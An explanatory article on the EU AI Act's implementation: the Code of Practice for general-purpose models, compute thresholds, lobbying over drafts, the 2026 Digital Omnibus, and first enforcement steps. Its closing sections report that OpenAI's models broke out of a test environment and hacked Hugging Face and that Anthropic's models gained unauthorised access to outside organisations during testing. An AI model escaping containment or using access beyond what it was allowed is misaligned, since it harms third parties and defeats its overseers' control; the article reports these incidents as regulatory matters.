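# The advice to work on implementing the EU AI Act rather than on new legislation

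## What the AI Act leaves to be decided after adoption

The AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Implementation means putting the adopted text into practice by writing codes, guidelines, technical standards and secondary legislation, setting up authorities, and enforcing the rules. Since 2024, several people and organisations in EU AI policy have put much of their effort into implementation, and career advisers have told newcomers to do the same rather than work on new legislation. This advice assumes that the legislators left important choices open when they adopted the Act.

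The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a compromise on it in December 2023. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine bans, the last of which legislators added in 2026. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, remain legal if their providers manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and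 publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as a source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society.

Much of the Act is general by design. The European Commission explains in its published Q&A that the law sets the results companies must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice. *From Code to Compliance*, a 2025 brief by Prović and Lisa Soder for the think tank Interface, gives the usual reason: very specific rules would be obsolete before anyone applied them, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance looks like. For GPAI models there was also a political reason. Neither Parliament nor the Council had originally proposed codes of practice for them. The codes were added in the closing negotiations,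 apparently after France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 to placing such models under untested norms. The parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner counted 39 pieces of secondary legislation and other documents that the Act left the Commission to produce, a count used in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Implementation Documents*.

### Who writes the later rules, and what force they have

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for GPAI models, published in July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Article 56 of the Act makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for organising such codes. The Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Act originally also let the Commission give a code general validity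 throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission may still impose common rules of its own if a code proves inadequate.

Signing the Code therefore gives a company only a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the practical benefits are considerable. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission undertakes to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must show by other means how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, so the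 Code can serve as a yardstick for them too. They can also expect more requests for information. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drafting the Code, while civil society organisations, academics and other experts "may support the process".

The Commission drafts and adopts guidelines, and can amend or withdraw them. Before it published the GPAI guidelines in July 2025, it held a month-long public consultation, took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, and presented an earlier version to the AI Board. Guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation, so a provider that follows a different one may have to defend it in court. Outsiders can contribute through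 the consultations, which require little more than a written submission.

Harmonised standards matter most for high-risk systems. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the Commission's request, and they take legal effect once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that builds its system to a harmonised standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A signatory of the Code has useful evidence of compliance but no such presumption. The Commission calls standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty". It requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of August 2025. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" in their place. Standards could eventually cover GPAI models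 as well, and the Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until they do.

Standards bodies are also the hardest of these venues for outsiders to enter. Prović notes that they usually allow only limited public input and that participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. Prović works at the AI Office, which organised the Code's more open process, and so has a stake in the comparison, though the point about fees does not depend on that comparison.

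Enforcement decisions bind the company concerned, subject to review by the Court of Justice. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own model. Outsiders have limited formal ways to influence enforcement. Downstream providers, which build products on someone else's model, may file a complaint against the model's provider. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. Anyone else who wants to take a direct part in these decisions has to work for an authority or supply evidence that its staff find useful.

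### From a duty in the Act to a fine

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first reaches the market, and that testing may be internal or done by independent outsiders. The article does not specify which protocols count as state of the art, how often a provider must test, or how much risk is too much.

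The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a procedure. As Prović describes it, a provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will identify and reduce risks and sets risk thresholds in advance. At predetermined points in development, it evaluates the model's capabilities and has testers try to make it misbehave. It compares the results with its thresholds and explicitly decides whether to deploy the model, add safeguards or stop. It sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases the model or shortly afterwards. In some circumstances it must also bring in external evaluators. The provider has to name who in the company is responsible for risk and give the safety teams adequate resources.

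Even the chapter leaves some questions open, since it requires state-of-the-art mitigations without naming them. Earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which Prović thinks would probably not protect employees in the United States. That change came after the Act was adopted, and no legislature voted on it.

If the AI Office reads a Model Report and doubts that the provider tested the model properly, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under Article 91 the Commission may then formally request the provider's documentation, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92 the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting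 the AI Board. Under Article 93 the Commission may require the provider to mitigate a risk or take the model off the market. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments during a dialogue at this stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 adds fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The legislators set the maximum fine in 2024, but officials decide whether a Model Report that lacks detail leads to a phone call, a formal request or a penalty.

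### How the Commission's guidelines set the compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies cannot measure either quality. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore set an indicative test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters and training examples in one figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. One of the Act's recitals mentions a billion parameters, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ FLOP.

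Whether a model meets the definition also depends on how general it is. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well, and a model below the compute threshold can fall inside it if it is unusually general. The choice of threshold still matters a great deal. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

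The consultation draft's threshold was about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final one, judging by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an analysis of that draft that gives a third of the threshold as 3 × 10²¹. The Commission explains in a footnote that some of its original reference models were academic and non-profit research projects, which it came to consider unrepresentative. It does not attribute the change to any respondent.

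The Act itself sets a separate threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold only by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional, but the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. According to Prović, the Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers, whereas about 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025. These counts are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models, but Prović still considers the threshold too crude.

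The guidelines also specify which compute counts towards the total. A provider must count the compute it uses to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it later discards. A provider that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model (distillation) need not count the compute used to train the parent. A capable distilled model can therefore stay below 10²⁵ FLOP even if its parent is far above that threshold. The Act's articles do not mention this exclusion, which appears in an annex to the non-binding guidelines.

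The Act also doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a company becomes a provider when its modification uses more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²³ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the original compute, takes on no provider duties. Above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification and the data used for it.

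If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed substitute applies:

| Original model | Line if the original compute is known | Line if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model without systemic risk | One third of the original compute | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| GPAI model with systemic risk | One third of the original compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The substitute threshold, for companies that do not know how much compute the original model was trained with, is usually stricter. If a systemic-risk model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, while one that does not know it can use only a third of that. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. When the Commission published the guidelines, it acknowledged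 that few modifications were large enough to cross the threshold and described the rule as primarily forward-looking.

### Timeline, August 2024 to August 2026

- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
- **14 November 2024:** The first draft of the Code of Practice appears. Two more drafts follow, on 19 December and 11 March 2025.
- **2 February 2025:** The first bans begin to apply. The Commission publishes guidelines on them two days later.
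- **22 April to 22 May 2025:** The Commission consults the public on its GPAI guidelines. The Act's deadline for the Code, 2 May, passes without a final text.
- **10 July 2025:** The independent experts submit the finished Code to the Commission.
- **18 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the GPAI guidelines.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties on GPAI providers begin to apply. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
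- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties take effect. Under the original timetable most high-risk rules would have started on the same day, with those for AI in regulated products following a year later, but the Digital Omnibus postponed both.

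## The case for working on implementation

People who recommend implementation work usually argue that the legislators left important questions in the Act open, and that small groups of officials and experts now settle them. Rules have little effect unless someone enforces them. Early decisions tend to set the pattern for later ones, and companies may follow the EU's rules in other markets too. Someone who knows the subject can therefore achieve more by working on a code, a guideline or an investigation than by campaigning for another law. No single author makes this whole argument, and some of its steps have much better evidence than others.

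### How well each step holds up

Few dispute that the legislators adopted an unfinished text. *The Finalized EU AI Act*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the law "far from final" and blames the rush to finish before the European elections of June 2024. Zenner, who took part in the negotiations as adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, recalls in Transcend's *4 things to watch for with the EU AI Act's implementation* (2024) that fast-moving technology, disputes within Parliament and time pressure left negotiators little chance to improve the text. He calls the Act "too vague right now". Roccia's *Scrutiny continues as the AI Act reaches implementation* reports that in September 2024 the Commission still had to produce at least 30 guidelines, codes and other instruments. That month Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations,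 called for the Commission to finish the guidelines on the bans and the Code of Practice.

Small groups do write the texts that settle the open points. Thirteen experts drafted the Code of Practice, and Commission officials write the guidelines. In April 2026 thirty civil society organisations, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), told the AI Office that discussions on the bans, high-risk classification and fundamental rights took place mainly between the Office and the AI Board. They said that anyone who wants to contribute often needs established networks, institutional knowledge and a base close to Brussels (ECNL, 2026). A small forum gives each participant more influence, but it also excludes most people who might follow the advice.

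The EU may not have enough staff to enforce the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" because its rules were unclear and the authorities lacked capacity. Zenner told Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*, that a shortage of people and money could make the Act fail. In *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, said that by July 2025 the Commission had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit. These accounts support the view that skilled staff are scarce, but they do not show how much difference one more person would make.

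Advocates mostly assume that early precedents last. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the nonprofit The Future Society give one reason they might. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they predict that American judges will treat the Code as a standard of reasonable care, so a company that ignores it risks losing negligence suits at home. They cite no such ruling. There are also reasons to expect early decisions to be revised. The Code is due for review by 2027, the Commission regards it as a stopgap until standards arrive, and legislators amended the Act itself within two years. Zenner told Sickinghe that "There will never be a final text". If so, implementation work will continue for years, but whoever shapes the first version may have to defend it repeatedly.

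There is a plausible technical reason to hope that companies will apply EU rules worldwide. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that changing a model for one market is much harder than changing an application, so a company is more likely to follow one set of model rules everywhere. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicts that the Code will have a global impact, but acknowledges that how far other countries will copy EU rules on AI is "hotly debated". Prović expects the EU to export fewer new rules, because the Code largely formalises what governments and companies had already agreed at the Seoul summit and in the G7. On that view, the EU mainly adds detail and legal force to practices that leading developers had already promised.

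### What the advocates have done

Zenner spent two weeks in 2024 reading the Act and the decision that set up the AI Office, because officials and outsiders were quoting conflicting numbers and deadlines. Zenner found 130 tasks for the Commission:

| Type of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting up the system of governance | 39 |
| Secondary legislation and other deliverables | 39 |
| Categories of enforcement activity | 34 |
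| Evaluating the law afterwards | 18 |

The deliverables include eight delegated acts, nine implementing acts, nine sets of guidelines and eight templates or benchmarks. Zenner hoped the list would help civil society, academics and small firms choose priorities, since they cannot follow everything. He also noticed that negotiators had replaced "AI Board" with "AI Office" in many chapters, in some cases after the political agreement of December 2023. Member states sit on the Board but not in the Office, so they gave up many of their powers, in his view probably without realising it.

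He appeals to industry as well as to public-interest groups. In the Transcend interview, he urges industry to use the participation rights it had asked for, since the Act will not work without outside technical input.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, republished Zenner's inventory on its website about the Act. It also publishes a newsletter on the Act every two weeks, which it says has more than 40,000 subscribers. The dated papers in FLI's *EU AI Act* overview run from a 2021 position paper on the draft law to comments on the scientific panel in November 2024. FLI's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the procedure for enforcement cases.

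This sequence suggests a move towards implementation, though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not mention one in describing its European priorities. The "About" page of its website names the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons. FLI's *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* (2024) calls for a well-resourced AI Office, but also for a revival of the AI Liability Directive, a separate bill that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm and that the Commission later dropped.

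The Future Society lists Oueslati's field as the implementation of the Act, especially for GPAI models. In June 2025, as the drafting of the Code was ending, Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to weaken the Code in exchange for companies' signatures. They argued that the Commission could adopt it without the companies' consent, perhaps in a stricter version. The legislators have since removed the power to give codes general validity, so the threat of acting without the companies' consent is now much weaker.

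In November 2026 The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, whose heads of state and government do not run the AI Office but can support or restrain it. Two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories want full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They want the Commission to follow its first requests for information with its stronger powers where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for instance on compute use and evaluation results. They also want the EU to back the Technology Stability Board, a new international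 body that Canada has proposed. These organisations therefore treat enforcement as a priority alongside new institutions.

The most detailed plan is ECNL's report for the European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest groups. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) argue that implementation and enforcement will decide whether the Act has any practical effect. They go through the Act provision by provision and suggest what to do about each. Under Article 6, for example, the provider of a system in a high-risk category may itself conclude that the system poses no significant risk, and so avoid most duties. Iwańska and colleagues advise groups to collect examples of systems that should not be exempt, submit them when the Commission writes its guidelines, and later search the public database for providers that exempted themselves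 without good reason.

Such openings can last a long time. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the Commission has to supply a template for this. Iwańska and colleagues also suggested that civil society and academics have a prototype of the template ready by early 2025. The Commission opened its own draft for comment only in November 2026, and according to Uuk it will accept feedback until 15 January 2027.

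The report recommends that funders pay for coordination, technical research, test cases and the time of people who sit on advisory bodies. In *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, the European AI & Society Fund announced that it was developing grants for groups that test the Act's new accountability mechanisms. The report also recommends continuing to work on legislation, by lobbying for stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and campaigning for a complete ban.

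They also caution funders about "longtermist/effective altruism groups", which in their view may draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. They name no organisation, but FLI's stated purpose of reducing extreme risks makes it similar to the groups they describe. Advocates of implementation agree much more on where to work than on what to ask for, so additional people will not all push for the same things.

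### The drafting of the Code as a test

The Code of Practice is the best available test of whether outsiders can influence implementation. Drafting began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees from model providers, other companies, civil society and academia. They split into four working groups and commented on three drafts, which the 13 experts wrote.

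Model providers had an additional channel. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, cites participants who described dedicated workshops between providers and the experts who chaired the groups. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were reportedly among the companies invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Their representatives could not unmute themselves in the ordinary meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

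The Commission rejected the complaint. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the drafters thank participants for feedback given "in provider workshops". Article 56 gives providers a larger role than civil society, which is a better defence. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Office to include civil society.

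The treatment of discrimination is better evidence of influence than access alone, because a specific request preceded a specific change. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which providers had to address, and "additional risks for consideration", which were optional. Google and Microsoft then gave member states' governments confidential papers arguing, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged among the optional risks, and the third draft put it there. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained the papers, concludes that the companies got their way. The drafters may have had other reasons, but the change closely matches the request. Because the papers went to governments, some of the lobbying took place outside the expert groups.

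In March 2025 a group of current and former MEPs, some of whom had helped to shape the Act, protested to the Commission about the change. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow through a code what the legislators had agreed. Civil society groups objected as well. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre brief to which experts from FLI and Pour Demain contributed, reports that the drafters dropped the two tiers from the final text. The final Code lists fundamental rights among the possible systemic risks, though Torchio and Goodger still want the AI Office to add discrimination by name. The critics therefore won back part of what they had lost, but with the help of politicians whose authority came from having written the law.

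The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. Early drafts required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a provider obtains from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. NEMO, a network of museum organisations, reports in *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* that the drafters turned most of the "best" or "reasonable" efforts back into firm commitments in the final version. In *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Benifei says that MEPs secured important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights, and that providers "obtained important concessions" too.

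Other claims of influence are weaker. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the nonprofit took part in all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text. But many participants wanted similar things, and the drafters were already building on existing international commitments, so the overlap does not show that the Partnership's advice changed anything. Torchio and Goodger do not trace the late removal of whistleblower protections to anyone's request, either.

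Participants' verdicts do not suggest that either side won decisively. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that none of the people he spoke to was fully satisfied, and that providers seemed the unhappiest. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, called the final version "more balanced" than the drafts but maintained that the Commission had put companies' interests first.

### Who signed, and what the signatures cost

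The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Chatham House quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe.

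Because signing was voluntary, companies could bargain over the text. The Commission wanted signatures to show that the Act was compatible with innovation, and a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a Code without the main providers would be "a joke". Bertuzzi told Jahangir that officials had proposed a grace period in private meetings with providers and acknowledged it only after press reports. Nemitz and Oueslati say that near the end, only leading US companies had access to the latest version of the text. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less open from around the third draft. Outside experts therefore had the most opportunity to influence the text while drafts were open for written comment, and the least in the closing weeks, when the Commission and the companies were settling the terms for signing.

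Critics also questioned the choice of consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and one of its two partners, the think tank CEPS, had several large technology companies as paying members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission should reject contractors with a vested commercial interest (Euronews, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but can be politically problematic. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, a modest role that still matters when the drafters have hundreds of submissions to read.

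Companies have similar advantages in standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the European bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Advocates of implementation work accept that companies have more staff, and treat this as a reason to take part. Iwańska and colleagues warn that without pressure from civil society, industry will use the process to loosen rules and widen loopholes. But Reporters Without Borders walked out of the Code process. A representative of another organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were helping to legitimise the result by staying, but risked an even weaker text if they left.

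The imbalance continued after the Code was finished. The Code's signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office. The European Commission says the Taskforce helps companies apply the Code coherently, and publishes its rules and membership. It had met four times by July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records that the fourth meeting covered the Code's safety and copyright chapters. The Advisory Forum, which the Act created to give companies, civil society and academics a formal voice, started much later. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later ECNL and its co-signatories were still asking who the members were. Uuk reports that at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI company, and began to discuss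 what to advise on.

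## The case that legislation and political will still decide the outcome

Implementation work depends on the text of the law and the Commission's willingness to enforce it, and implementers control neither. As Bertuzzi recalls in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the original plan for the AI Act covered only applications of AI, and policymakers added the GPAI rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Without that decision, there would be no Code of Practice for models, and the AI Office would have no model providers to question. People who doubt the advice can also point out that legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, before they had ever applied, and that the Commission has a record of hesitating to penalize American companies when the US government threatens tariffs.

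### How late standards reopened the law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

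| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late. Without a standard, a company that sells recruitment software would have had to work out for itself what counts as adequate risk management or human oversight, and in some countries it would have had no functioning authority to ask. The Commission could have written common specifications to fill the gap, but it asked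 legislators to move the deadline instead. Christoph explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the draft tied the delay to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. The adopted law sets new dates that don't depend on whether standards are ready.

Before the Commission came to favour a delay, its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, opposed one and insisted that standards and national authorities had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Her position became hard to defend when the standards and authorities were not ready.

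Advocates of implementation can argue from this episode that more skilled people in the standards committees might have prevented the delay. Their opponents can reply that the committees had been working since 2023, while legislators changed the law in only eight months. Finishing the standards on time would have removed the main official reason for the delay, but perhaps not the pressure for it. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), found that fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act's implementation.

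The Omnibus changed the substance of the Act as well as its timetable. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. The new definition of that term covers a system only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and excludes systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance. Legislators also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough of it, and now have to take measures to support its development. Guidelines could have clarified the old wording of either provision but could not have replaced it.

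Legislators used the same law to add protection by banning providers from selling systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Campaigners against "nudification" apps needed an amendment to get this explicit ban. The amendment has also created more implementation work, because officials will now have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

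Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the legislators changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, better standards will help companies comply with mistaken requirements, which only legislators can correct. However, her criticism concerns the high-risk rules, and she says much less about the duties on model providers.

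Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports that digital-rights groups think the EU's simplification drive goes too far. The delay hurts the people they represent, because someone rejected by a recruitment system in 2026 must wait another sixteen months for the Act's safeguards to apply. Stan also cites Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found simplification too slow and complicated. The Commission plans a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of its digital laws, for early 2027, so further amendments are quite possible.

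The duties on GPAI providers survived largely intact. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement against them. Legislators removed the power to give codes general validity but otherwise left the basis of the Code of Practice alone. They also expanded the AI Office's role, and it now enforces the bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It does the same for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. People who worked on the GPAI rules between 2024 and 2026 therefore kept most of the results, but the high-risk deadline that others had prepared for moved.

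### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission used the mildest of its new powers within weeks of gaining them. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent GPAI providers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents GPAI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. On 26 August, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*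 (2026).

Accounts of these requests differ slightly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that selected developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about security. The security questions covered how developers protect a model from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators receive, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Code's general commitments leave room for weak compliance on these subjects, so detailed answers could be useful to the regulator.

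A second round concerned incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, as 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both later supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October, as Constantin recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

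The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

The Commission's public language was much stronger than its formal action. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 6 December, it had announced no formal investigation, corrective measure or fine against any GPAI provider. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it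 had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

Four months without a fine is weak evidence of reluctance to enforce the AI Act. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, whose rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined no one in the first year. Christoph thinks these proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. In May 2026 he wanted the AI Office to begin with routine requests rather than wait for a serious failure, and it broadly did.

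The AI Office also prefers to settle problems informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues may improve companies' practices, but they are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office is applying effective pressure or being too patient.

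### Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on a gap in the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the resulting dispute on 14 October.

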